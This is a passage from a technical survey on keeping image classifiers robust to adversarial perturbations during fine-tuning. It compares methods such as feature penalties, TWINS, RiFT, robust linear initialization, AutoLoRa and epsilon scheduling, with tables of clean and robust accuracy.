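|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% | 5.5% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% | 18.8% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% | 22.2% |
| 0.01 | 77.73% | 17.55% | 22.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% | 25.4% |
| Frozen backbone | 72.05% | 17.70% | 24.6% |

The smallest λ gives the near-total loss already described. At λ = 0.005, the model matches the frozen backbone's robust accuracy and classifies 7.3 points more of the clean images correctly, which is the best argument for the method. However, an attack overturns a slightly larger share of its correct answers than of the frozen model's (last column). Shafahi and colleagues similarly attribute part of the rise in robust accuracy at λ = 0.1 to a better classifier overall. The frozen model also trained with cropping and flipping, so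 the comparison is not exact.

Most of the trade-off happens in a narrow range of λ, between 0.001 and 0.0025, where clean accuracy falls by about four points and robust accuracy more than triples. A developer would have to find this range by trial and error for each backbone, because the penalty's strength is proportional to the scale of the features.

The right λ also depends on the task. When the new task was the other half of CIFAR-100's classes, λ = 0.005 left 10.52% robust accuracy, against 15.86% with a frozen backbone. At 0.01 the model nearly matched the frozen one in robustness (15.68%) and had higher clean accuracy (63.32% against 58.48%). But λ = 0.0001 was enough for fine-tuning a robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images. Clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.38%, and robust accuracy from 22.76% to 23.95%. A network already trained on its task probably has less to gain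 from new fragile features, so a weaker penalty can keep it close to its robust state.

### Why matching clean features is not enough

The penalty compares the two backbones only on unaltered images, while robustness concerns altered ones. The triangle inequality shows what is missing. For an allowed input change $\delta$,

$$\|g_\theta(x+\delta)-g_\theta(x)\| \le \|g_\theta(x+\delta)-g_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)\| + \|g_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)-g_{\theta_0}(x)\| + \|g_{\theta_0}(x)-g_\theta(x)\| .$$

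The middle term on the right is small if the original backbone was robust on these images, and the penalty keeps the last term small. The objective does not limit the first term, which is the gap between the two backbones on the attacked image.

That gap can be large even when the clean features match. Suppose the input is a single number, the robust backbone computes $g_{\theta_0}(x) = x$, and the training inputs are all multiples of 0.1. A new backbone that computes $x + 0.5\sin(20\pi x)$ agrees with the old one on every training input, so its penalty is zero. But adding 0.025 to a training input moves the old feature by 0.025 and the new one by 0.525, which is 21 times as far.

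*How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021) found this failure in real networks. A small "student" network trained from scratch to reproduce the outputs of a robust "teacher" on clean CIFAR-10 images had only 5.97% robust accuracy. Also training it to match the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the pixels raised robust accuracy to 17.81% and improved clean accuracy. On ImageNet, gradient matching raised robust accuracy from 1.5% to 37.5%.

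Their analysis explains why the gradient helps. If $f_0$ is the teacher and $f$ the student, then for any change of size at most ε,

$$\left|L(f(x+\delta),y)-L(f_0(x+\delta),y)\right| \le \gamma+\gamma_0+L(f(x),y)+L(f_0(x),y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(f(x),y)-\nabla_x L(f_0(x),y)\| .$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\gamma_0$ measure how far each network's loss departs from a straight line near the image. Matching clean outputs affects only the two clean losses, so the student's loss can still be much steeper than the teacher's, or more sharply curved, and either would let an attack succeed.

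Shafahi's penalty nevertheless preserved robustness, probably in large part because training started from the robust weights. Shao's student started from random weights and could learn any function that matched the teacher's outputs on clean images. With a robust starting point, the penalty is initially zero, and gradient descent may never reach functions that match the original model on clean images but differ from it elsewhere. This makes robustness more likely to survive but doesn't guarantee it.

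Projected updates can also preserve a layer's output on clean images but not on attacked ones. Gradient projection memory, which *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) cites, is a method for learning tasks in sequence. In outline, if a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, the method restricts each update $\Delta W$ so that $\Delta W h$ is zero for inputs that were important in earlier tasks, which leaves the layer's output for those inputs unchanged. If an attack shifts the input to $h+e$, the update still changes the output by $\Delta W e$, unless the protected directions also cover $e$. Protecting robustness this way would therefore require storing directions from attacked images as well.

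Another remedy is to penalise the shift under attack directly. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, adapted the loss bound of Nern and colleagues and added this term to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta}\|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\|_2 .$$

The penalty resembles the adversarial sensitivity score but measures the logits, so it also covers the head. The team used it when fine-tuning a robust model against a new type of attack on the same task. Without the penalty, fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 model against StAdv, which bends images slightly, reduced its accuracy under the original ℓ2 attack from 69.70% to 45.45%. With the penalty, accuracy fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%.

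Part of that difference comes from the initial training, which also used the penalty. Before fine-tuning, the model already classified 48.23% of the StAdv images correctly, against 2.08% without the penalty, so it had less to learn. When the team applied the penalty only during fine-tuning, on 144 pairs of old and new attacks, it usually improved accuracy against whichever attack in the pair lowered accuracy more, by more than eight points in the best case. Replacing the attack in the penalty with random noise often reduced accuracy. Forgetting also built up as the model was fine-tuned on two further attacks, one at a time and without the earlier ones. Even with the penalty, its accuracy under StAdv fell from 61.50% to 25.77%. Training on earlier attacks alongside each new one kept it at 58.50%.

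### TWINS and the statistics from pretraining

In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the feature penalty on a larger backbone, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. They computed the penalty on attacked images, which closes the gap described above, and combined it with adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255. Neither clean nor robust accuracy improved on CIFAR-10, and on Caltech-256 clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. Training on some of the original ImageNet data alongside the new task failed in the same ways.

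The team suggests that both approaches may constrain the model too strongly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they tried values of λ down to 0.00001, where the penalty should have little effect. The difference in perturbation budgets may also contribute, because tying the features to a backbone trained for 4/255 could hinder a model that has to withstand 8/255.

TWINS retains something much smaller from pretraining, the means and standard deviations in the batch-normalisation layers. It uses two networks that share all their other weights. The Frozen Net normalises with the pretraining statistics, and the Adaptive Net normalises with those of the current batch, as in ordinary training. Each update goes as follows:

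1. PGD attacks a batch of $B$ downstream images through the Adaptive Net.
2. Half of the attacked images pass through the Adaptive Net and the other half through the Frozen Net.
3. The program adds the two losses and updates the shared weights.

With $g_a$ and $g_f$ for the adaptive and frozen backbones and $\tilde{x}$ for an attacked image, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B/2}L(Wg_a(\tilde{x}_i),y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i=B/2+1}^{B}L(Wg_f(\tilde{x}_i),y_i).$$

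After training, the developer keeps only the Adaptive Net. Because TWINS splits each batch, it takes hardly more compute than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Every update uses attacked images, so some of the final robustness comes from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The experiments do not show that TWINS could preserve robustness through clean fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for its effect. One is that the pretraining statistics carry information that helps robustness. When they replaced the means with zero and the standard deviations with one, both clean and robust accuracy fell. This version still sometimes beat plain adversarial fine-tuning, so the information in the statistics can't explain the whole effect.

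Their other reason concerns the gradients. If the weights feeding an ordinary batch-normalisation layer double, the layer divides the doubling out, so its output stays the same and the gradient for those weights halves. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, therefore inflates the gradients along with their noise. Fixed statistics break this link between weight size and gradient size. The team measured larger gradients with TWINS than with plain adversarial fine-tuning, but no clear increase in their relative variation. Robust accuracy also fell less late in training with TWINS. On CIFAR-100 it dropped 0.52 points from the best epoch to the last, compared with 2.86 for plain adversarial fine-tuning.

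The same measurements show that TWINS moves the weights away from their pretrained values faster than plain adversarial fine-tuning does, which the team counts as an advantage. Only the normalisation in half of the computation stays close to the robust state.

The table gives averages over three runs, as clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| New task | Adversarial fine-tuning | With TWINS |
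|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.81% / 47.56% | 91.56% / 48.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.02% / 24.93% | 70.95% / 26.06% |
| Caltech-256 | 75.31% / 43.39% | 76.92% / 42.43% |
| CUB200 (birds) | 65.51% / 23.25% | 67.89% / 21.89% |
| Stanford Dogs | 59.50% / 11.90% | 65.25% / 13.95% |

Clean accuracy rose on every task, by 2.7 points on average. Robust accuracy rose on three tasks and fell on two, for an average gain of about 0.5 points. The paper's headline figure of 1.21 points comes from a table that reports the more robust of two runs for each method.

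The gain on CIFAR-100 also depends on the baseline's settings. The headline comparison is 26.73% for TWINS against 23.47% for plain adversarial fine-tuning, but that baseline figure is the lowest of four results with different amounts of weight decay. The highest baseline result was 27.16%, against 27.81% for the best TWINS run. TWINS improves clean accuracy fairly reliably, but its effect on robust accuracy is small and uneven.

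### Changing only the least critical layer

Robustness Critical Fine-Tuning (RiFT) limits where the network may change. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, start with an adversarially trained network and ask how much damage a small change to each layer could do. If $R$ is the loss under attack and $\theta_i$ the weights of layer $i$, the layer's robust criticality is

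$$\mathrm{MRC}_i=\max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\|\le 0.1\|\theta_i\|} R(\theta+\Delta\theta_i)-R(\theta).$$

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer in the second of four stages raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst change to one layer in the last stage raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, to almost zero.

RiFT picks the layer with the lowest score, freezes the rest and trains that layer on clean images for ten epochs. It then mixes the old and new weights:

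$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{robust}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} .$$

The developer chooses the α that gives the highest clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy within 0.1 points of the original. This value is usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Zhu and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a layer within the 10% limit cannot raise the loss under attack by more than the layer's criticality. This follows from the definition of criticality, which takes the worst case over all such changes. The bound doesn't hold in practice, because they estimated the worst case by gradient ascent on a fixed set of attacked images, which can miss the true worst case, and did not enforce the limit during fine-tuning.

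On the ResNet-18, RiFT raised clean accuracy from 81.46% to 83.44%, while accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 8/255 went from 53.63% to 53.65%. Across three architectures and three datasets, clean accuracy rose by 0.48 to 2.53 points and robust accuracy changed by between −0.02 and +0.10 points. Robust accuracy stayed stable partly because the rule for choosing α excludes any mixture that lowers it by more than 0.1 points. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 0.56 to 2.16 points.

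A comparison on the same ResNet-18 shows how much the choice of layer matters.

| Layers fine-tuned on clean images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| Five least critical layers | 83.70% | 52.35% |
| Most critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |

Fine-tuning the least critical layer worked best, but only by about a point. Fine-tuning the most critical layer lowered robust accuracy by 1.15 points, and fine-tuning every layer lowered it by less than a point. A deliberately harmful change could lower it by 53 points, so ordinary clean training evidently does not push the weights in the worst direction.

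These mild losses contrast with the near-total losses in transfers to a new dataset. In RiFT, the network continued training on its original data at a low learning rate and needed no new head. RiFT is therefore evidence that a robust model can gain some clean accuracy on the task it already performs with little loss of robustness. Zhu and colleagues did not transfer a model to new classes or test it with AutoAttack.

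Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, apply a similar idea to new tasks. Their method, Gen-AF, first fine-tunes an ordinary self-supervised encoder adversarially at a very low learning rate, with a penalty that preserves the relative positions of clean images in feature space. It then ranks the layers by their importance to robustness and trains only the least important ones on clean images. They tested it on ten kinds of encoder and six datasets, using attacks prepared on the public encoder. As with ZePAD, these results do not show that the finished model would resist an attacker who has its weights.

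Wang and colleagues do the opposite, updating only the 5% or so of weights with the largest gradients under attack. Setting those weights to zero in an adversarially fine-tuned model reduced robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% left it at 39.48%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so these weights matter for more than robustness. The two choices are compatible because Zhu's team wanted to add clean accuracy without disturbing existing robustness, while Wang's team started with ordinary models and had to build robustness.

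### Mixing robust and clean weights

The last step of RiFT, mixing two sets of weights, can also serve as a method by itself. For a linear head on a fixed backbone it is easy to analyse. Mixing the heads mixes the logits in the same proportion, so the correct class's lead over a rival becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,m_0+\alpha\,m_1,$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the leads in the two original models. If both models classify an attacked image correctly, every mixture does too. If the robust model leads by 1 and the clean model trails by 3, the mixture is correct only when α is below 0.25.

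Mixing the weights of deep networks does not simply mix their outputs, and the blend of two good models can be a bad one. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) deals with this by starting every model from the same robust classifier. It adversarially fine-tunes copies against attacks in different norms, which can take as little as one epoch, then mixes their weights to balance the kinds of robustness. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) shares most of the network between clean and attacked images and gives each kind of image its own small set of weights. Averaging the two sets produces a single network, and changing their proportions smoothly trades clean accuracy for robustness. This network performs nearly as well as running both versions and combining their predictions, with half the computation.

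Both methods use adversarial training to produce at least one of the models they mix. The better-known WiSE-FT mixes a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version for a different purpose. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) describes its benefit as robustness to data from outside the training distribution, which is little evidence of robustness to attacks. The paper also notes that WiSE-FT works only for models that can already classify the new images without further training.

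A robust backbone with no head for the new classes cannot classify them. A developer could first train a head on the frozen backbone, then fine-tune a copy of the whole model on clean images and mix the weights of the two models. The frozen model would contribute inherited robustness and the fine-tuned model clean accuracy. RiFT's results make this worth trying, but RiFT mixed models that differed in only one layer, and the task had not changed.

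## Adversarial training during fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning usually gives far higher robust accuracy than clean fine-tuning. It also makes the source of the robustness harder to identify, because this kind of fine-tuning can add robustness as well as remove it.

### How much of the robustness is new

To separate inherited from acquired robustness, Hua and colleagues used backbones adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255, while the attacks in fine-tuning and testing used 8/255. The table gives a Swin transformer's clean accuracy on Caltech256, then its accuracy under ten steps of PGD. The acquired share is the part of the final robust accuracy that the clean run lacked. Visual prompt tuning, one of the methods, freezes the backbone and adds trainable inputs to each attention layer.

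| Weights trained | Robust backbone, clean fine-tuning | Robust backbone, adversarial fine-tuning | Acquired share | Ordinary backbone, adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.89% / 0.16% | 77.35% / 49.13% | 99.7% | 62.71% / 34.77% |
| Adapters | 87.35% / 3.90% | 80.24% / 52.73% | 92.6% | 41.48% / 10.27% |
| LoRA | 87.24% / 1.49% | 77.02% / 50.25% | 97.0% | 0.29% / 0.28% |
| Bias terms | 88.49% / 0.79% | 79.50% / 52.43% | 98.5% | 1.44% / 1.44% |
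| Visual prompts | 86.61% / 11.50% | 79.74% / 53.07% | 78.3% | 45.22% / 18.36% |
| Head only | 85.01% / 47.10% | 81.79% / 54.47% | 13.5% | 25.92% / 0.60% |

Linear probing was the only method where most of the final robustness came from pretraining. Adversarial training added only 7.37 points there, but it supplied most of the robustness with every other method. Training few parameters was not enough to preserve the backbone's robustness. Bias-only tuning leaves every weight matrix in the backbone unchanged, yet robust accuracy was below 1% after fine-tuning on clean images.

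Robust pretraining is more valuable than the acquired share suggests. Full adversarial fine-tuning reached 49.13% robust accuracy from the robust backbone and 34.77% from the ordinary one, a difference of about 14 points, even though by this measure it inherited almost no robustness. A robust backbone seems to be a better starting point for building robustness, even when clean fine-tuning from it would leave none.

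The shares also depend on the task and the attack budget. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training accounted for 41% of the robustness under linear probing, because the clean-trained head had only 21.91% robust accuracy. On Stanford Dogs, adversarial linear probing was the most robust of the six methods under AutoAttack at 4/255, the pretraining budget, with 73.5% robust accuracy. At 8/255 it was fifth, with 30.9%. Testing at 8/255 therefore probably makes the inherited part look smaller than testing at 4/255 would.

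### Starting from a robust head

Since linear probing preserves robustness well but cannot adapt the features, Hua and colleagues combined it with other methods. Robust linear initialization (RoLI) has two stages:

1. Freeze the robust backbone and train a new head on attacked images.
2. Start from that head and adversarially fine-tune the whole model, or the smaller set of weights that the chosen method updates.

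In the second stage, any added LoRA or adapter weights start at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did after the first stage.

Across four fine-tuning methods and five datasets, RoLI raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.88 points and robust accuracy by an average of 2.44 points compared with starting from a random head. Full fine-tuning benefited most, with an average robust gain of 6.21 points, while the gains for LoRA, adapters and bias-only tuning ranged from 0.46 to 2.20 points. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

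| New task | Adversarial linear probing | Full fine-tuning, random head | Full fine-tuning with RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.16% / 37.30% | 93.02% / 59.12% | 94.18% / 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.65% / 25.46% | 74.36% / 35.62% | 76.25% / 37.38% |
| Caltech256 | 81.79% / 54.47% | 77.35% / 49.13% | 83.78% / 55.42% |
| CUB200 (birds) | 69.88% / 24.56% | 70.83% / 31.55% | 74.28% / 32.03% |
| Stanford Dogs | 91.55% / 45.45% | 65.85% / 24.79% | 91.55% / 45.57% |

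Stanford Dogs accounts for two-thirds of RoLI's average gain in robust accuracy under full fine-tuning. Without this dataset, the average gain is about 2.6 points. On Stanford Dogs, the second stage barely changed the accuracy of the linear probe that RoLI started from, so the improvement came from avoiding the damage that full fine-tuning did when it started from a random head. The dataset takes its photographs from ImageNet, which probably explains why the frozen features suited it so well. On the bird dataset, RoLI lowered the robust accuracy of the three parameter-efficient methods by 1.5 to 4.2 points.

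A developer can estimate whether adversarial linear probing will do well by first running clean linear probing and clean full fine-tuning, which both take little compute. Hua and colleagues found that adversarial linear probing tended to match adversarial full fine-tuning in robustness when clean linear probing matched clean full fine-tuning in accuracy. The correlation between the two comparisons was 0.896 across 51 models.

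RoLI takes a lot of compute because it needs two rounds of adversarial training. Training the initial head on clean images avoids one of these rounds and keeps part of the benefit. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning from a clean-trained head reached 52.85% robust accuracy, compared with 49.13% from a random head and 55.42% from RoLI. On CIFAR-10, a clean-trained head helped by only 0.22 points.

### Separating the clean and adversarial objectives

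Training only on attacked images tends to lower clean accuracy, so many developers include clean images too. A common loss for this, called TRADES, is

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\,D(f(\tilde{x}),f(x)),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked image and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's predicted probabilities differ between the two images. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards giving the same answer under attack, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

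Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, found that these two terms push the backbone's weights in different directions. They measured the cosine similarity between the two terms' gradients with respect to those weights, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when they conflict. The similarity was low throughout fine-tuning. It was somewhat higher with TWINS, which uses two sets of normalisation statistics and also produced more robust models.

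AutoLoRa gives the clean objective its own weights. It adds a low-rank branch $BA$, the product of two narrow matrices, to the backbone's weights $\theta$. Clean images pass through the backbone with the branch, and attacked images pass through the backbone alone. The loss for one image is

$$\lambda_1 L(Wg_{\theta+BA}(x),y)+(1-\lambda_1)L(Wg_\theta(\tilde{x}),y)+\lambda_2 D(Wg_\theta(\tilde{x}),Wg_{\theta+BA}(x)).$$

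The first term trains the branch and the head but treats $\theta$ as fixed. The other two terms train the backbone to classify the attacked image correctly and to match the branch's prediction for the clean one, so the backbone still learns indirectly from clean images. The separation is incomplete because both objectives update the shared head.

Despite the name, AutoLoRa updates every weight in the backbone. At the default setting, the branch increases the number of weights by less than 5%, and the developer discards it after training.

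The program sets $\lambda_1 = 1-a$ and $\lambda_2 = 6a$, where $a$ is the share of clean training images that the model classifies correctly through the branch. When $a$ is 0.4, the three terms have weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 2.4. When $a$ reaches 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.9 and 5.4. Training moves from clean images towards attacked ones as the branch becomes more accurate. The program also halves the learning rate when robust accuracy on validation images stops improving.

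Xu and colleagues tested AutoLoRa with two robust ImageNet backbones on six datasets. With a ResNet-50, average accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 31.9% for AutoLoRa, 30.7% for TWINS and 30.2% for the TRADES loss. Average clean accuracy was 66.9% for AutoLoRa, 67.1% for TWINS and 64.9% for TRADES. AutoLoRa's gain in robust accuracy over TWINS ranged from 0.27 points on CIFAR-10 to 3.03 on Stanford Dogs. AutoLoRa had the highest robust accuracy in all 12 combinations of backbone and dataset, though its advantage was small. All the scores are somewhat inflated because the team chose each model's best checkpoint by its robust accuracy on the test set.

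It is less clear that removing the gradient conflict caused AutoLoRa's gain. The automatic learning rate probably wasn't the cause, since adding it to TWINS slightly lowered robust accuracy on all four datasets tested. But AutoLoRa also trains the backbone to imitate the predictions of a separately trained branch, which might help even if the gradients didn't conflict.

Hua and colleagues report much higher scores for RoLI than for TWINS or AutoLoRa, but they used a Swin transformer for RoLI and took the other scores from work that used a ResNet-50. So their comparison does not show which fine-tuning method is better.

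### Whether an ordinary backbone is enough

Robust backbones are rare, but Hua and colleagues argue that parameter-efficient methods need one. On Caltech256, none of the five methods that train only part of the model exceeded 20% robust accuracy when they started from an ordinary backbone, even with adversarial fine-tuning. The same methods reached 45% to 54% when they started from robust backbones. Ordinary pretraining on a much larger dataset, as in CLIP, did not close the gap.

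The low scores reflect at least two different problems. LoRA and bias-only tuning of the ordinary Swin gave clean accuracies of 0.29% and 1.44% on Caltech256, so those models had barely learned the task. Adversarial linear probing learned part of the task, reaching 25.92% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was only 0.60% because the frozen features were too fragile for a linear head to classify robustly. A better training procedure might fix the first problem, but it cannot change the frozen features that cause the second.

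On CIFAR-10, there is weaker evidence that a robust backbone is needed. LoRA gave the ordinary Swin 47.67% robust accuracy, not far below the 51.79% from full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues updated only the weights with the largest gradients under attack. Starting from an ordinary ViT-B, their method gave higher robust accuracy than full adversarial fine-tuning under all four attacks they used, and 2.83 points more than LoRA under PGD-20. Training few weights therefore does not in itself prevent a model from becoming robust, at least on an easy task with plenty of data.

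The amount of fine-tuning data may matter a lot. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-18 with AutoLoRa and measured 27.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 32.71% from a backbone robustly pretrained at 4/255. On a texture dataset with only 2,760 training images, the ordinary backbone reached 9.63% and the robust one 27.34%. Even a backbone pretrained at 1/255 reached 24.41% there, so a little robust pretraining provided most of the benefit. The two tasks differ in more than size, but it makes sense that a small dataset would not be enough to make an ordinary backbone robust.

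### Raising the attack budget gradually

Ngnawé and colleagues instead attribute failures with ordinary backbones to strong attacks from the first epoch, which delay learning of the new task. They adversarially fine-tuned all the weights of an ordinary Swin for 50 epochs at 4/255. Accuracy on clean validation images first exceeded 5% around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on a dataset of car models, and after epoch 30 on a dataset of aircraft variants. With clean fine-tuning, it rose from the first epoch. The correlation between longer delays and lower final accuracy was above 0.9. The aircraft model finished with 7.70% clean accuracy.

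Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with clean fine-tuning and then raises the budget in a straight line. If $\varepsilon$ is the target budget and $t$ the epoch, the budget used in training is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \varepsilon\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] \varepsilon & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

with $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$. For a target of 8/255, the budget is zero until epoch 12, reaches 3.2/255 at epoch 22 and stays at 8/255 from epoch 37.

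The team tested six ordinary backbones on five datasets. The table averages all 30 combinations.

| Target budget | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at the target | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Fixed | 38.2% | 20.6% | 29.2% |
| 4/255 | Gradual | 76.2% | 36.0% | 56.6% |
| 8/255 | Fixed | 19.4% | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 8/255 | Gradual | 69.3% | 21.7% | 44.5% |

The gradual schedule raised clean accuracy and expected robustness in every combination. But with a target of 4/255, a fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy at that target in nine of the 30 combinations, mostly on tasks where it had not caused a long delay. The attack was a ten-step PGD variant that adjusts its own step size. Switching to AutoAttack lowered the scheduled Swin models' robust accuracy by at most 1.2 points in the four cases checked, so a weak attack does not explain the gains.

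Expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets up to the target, is

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon}\mathrm{Acc}(e)\,de,$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(e)$ is accuracy under an attack with budget $e$. The team estimates it by measuring accuracy at steps of 1/255 and joining the points with straight lines. If accuracy is 80%, 74%, 67%, 59% and 50% at budgets from 0 to 4/255, expected robustness is about 66%.

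This average can hide weakness at the target. A model with accuracies of 90%, 70%, 45%, 20% and 5% has an expected robustness of 45.6%. Another model, with accuracies of 50%, 48%, 46%, 43% and 40%, has an expected robustness of 45.5%, although it is eight times as accurate under the strongest attack. The measure suits a setting where attacks vary in size. If attackers can use the full budget, they normally will, so robust accuracy at the target is the relevant measure in that case.

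Results also depend on the shape of the schedule. On the car dataset, jumping from clean images to 4/255 at epoch 12 left the Swin with 1.90% clean accuracy. Raising the budget from epoch 5 to epoch 25 gave 81.10% clean and 48.60% robust accuracy, compared with 84.70% and 43.20% for the standard schedule. A developer who cares most about robustness at the target budget might prefer an earlier ramp. Choosing a random budget for each epoch often failed, probably because strong attacks could still come early.

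A comparison with robust backbones shows how far the schedule can replace robust pretraining. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, at 4/255.

| New task | Ordinary backbone, fixed budget | Ordinary backbone, gradual budget | Robust backbone, fixed budget | Robust backbone, gradual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.60% / 4.50% | 78.40% / 38.00% | 78.30% / 62.00% | 80.20% / 49.70% |
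| Caltech256 | 83.27% / 61.54% | 89.41% / 61.45% | 85.20% / 67.11% | 87.92% / 66.89% |
| Cars | 69.60% / 43.20% | 88.90% / 57.70% | 86.10% / 68.40% | 88.40% / 63.90% |

With the gradual schedule, the ordinary backbone matched or exceeded the robust one in clean accuracy. But the robust backbone with a fixed budget still had higher robust accuracy, by 24 points on aircraft, about 11 on cars and 6 on Caltech256, even though the ordinary backbone had a larger pretraining dataset.

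Although the schedule helps an ordinary backbone, it lowered the robust backbone's robust accuracy on aircraft from 62.00% to 49.70%. The first 12 epochs of clean fine-tuning probably removed some of the inherited robustness, and the later epochs did not fully restore it.

These results show that full adversarial fine-tuning can make an ordinary backbone fairly robust, and that some earlier failures came from the training procedure. They do not refute Hua and colleagues' claim about parameter-efficient methods, because Ngnawé and colleagues updated all the weights and left LoRA for future work. The schedule might well help LoRA and bias-only tuning where those methods failed to learn the task.

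### A comparison of 40 backbones

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests the value of robust pretraining on a larger scale. It covers 40 backbones, six small datasets, two adversarial losses and three ways of fine-tuning, for a total of 1,440 configurations. All training attacks used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Its ranking combines clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack in three norms, and accuracy on images with common corruptions.

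Robust backbones took the top three places in both adversarial linear probing and five-epoch full fine-tuning. When full fine-tuning lasted 50 epochs, the best configuration with a robust backbone came ninth out of 80. The winner was an ordinary ConvNeXt fine-tuned with the TRADES loss. Its accuracy averaged 66% over all datasets and conditions, compared with about 43% for the best linear probe and 41% for the best five-epoch model. Robust pretraining therefore helped most when fine-tuning could change little because the backbone was frozen or training was short.

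Robust pretraining may still be useful with longer training. Only five of the 40 backbones were robust, and they were pretrained on the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, while the winning ConvNeXt was pretrained on the version with about 22,000. The broader dataset may have helped more than robustness did. The combined ranking also includes performance on clean and corrupted images, not just under attack.

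The benchmark also suggests using a different loss from the one in pretraining when fine-tuning a robust backbone for 50 epochs, because five of the six best results came from doing so. However, all five robust backbones were pretrained with standard adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant using TRADES. Since TRADES also did better overall, we can't tell from this experiment whether the change itself helped.

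### Reducing the cost

Adversarial fine-tuning is slow mainly because of the attacks, so training fewer weights saves little time. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, timed 40 epochs of training a Swin transformer on Caltech256. On clean images, full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours and linear probing took 0.71. With seven-step PGD attacks, full fine-tuning took 13.50 hours and linear probing took 11.98, because each attack runs through the whole network even when training updates only the head.

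Replacing seven-step PGD with the single-step FGSM attack cuts training time to about a quarter, because each batch needs two gradient calculations (one for the attack and one for the weight update) instead of eight. Training from scratch with FGSM often leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the single-step attack but suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD.

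Zhao and Bagchi found no such collapse at the usual perturbation budgets when they started from robust backbones. Averaged over five datasets and four fine-tuning methods, a Swin trained with FGSM had lower robust accuracy than one trained with PGD, by 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was higher by 0.35 points at 4/255 and 1.21 points at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, which they ran on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, the average drop in robust accuracy from using FGSM instead of PGD was at most half a point.

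FGSM also makes RoLI faster. On Stanford Dogs at 4/255, using FGSM in both stages cut the total time from 749 minutes to 182, while robust accuracy fell from 64.64% to 64.56%. At 8/255, robust accuracy fell by 1.22 points.

With FGSM, full fine-tuning began to overfit at a perturbation budget of 12/255, and at 16/255 the best robust accuracy was 10 points below that of PGD. Linear probing did not collapse even at 32/255, perhaps because the frozen features make it harder for the model to learn a defence that works only against FGSM. All these experiments started from robust backbones, so FGSM may be less stable with ordinary ones.

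Adversarial training during fine-tuning may not be worthwhile when labelled images are scarce. Using subsets of CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues found that a clean-trained head on a frozen robust backbone did best in this setting, and a repeat on CIFAR-10 showed the same general pattern. On CIFAR-100, the clean-trained head had higher clean accuracy than the adversarially trained models at every dataset size, and it took about a third of the time to train. An appendix describes adversarial runs that trained only the last layer, so the comparison may not cover adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network.

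## Certified robustness after fine-tuning

Almost every robustness figure given so far for a fine-tuned model comes from an attack, and a stronger attack could lower it. A stronger attack can't lower certified accuracy, but large networks are hard to certify. The most widely used method for them is randomized smoothing, which certifies a prediction by majority vote over noisy copies of the image.
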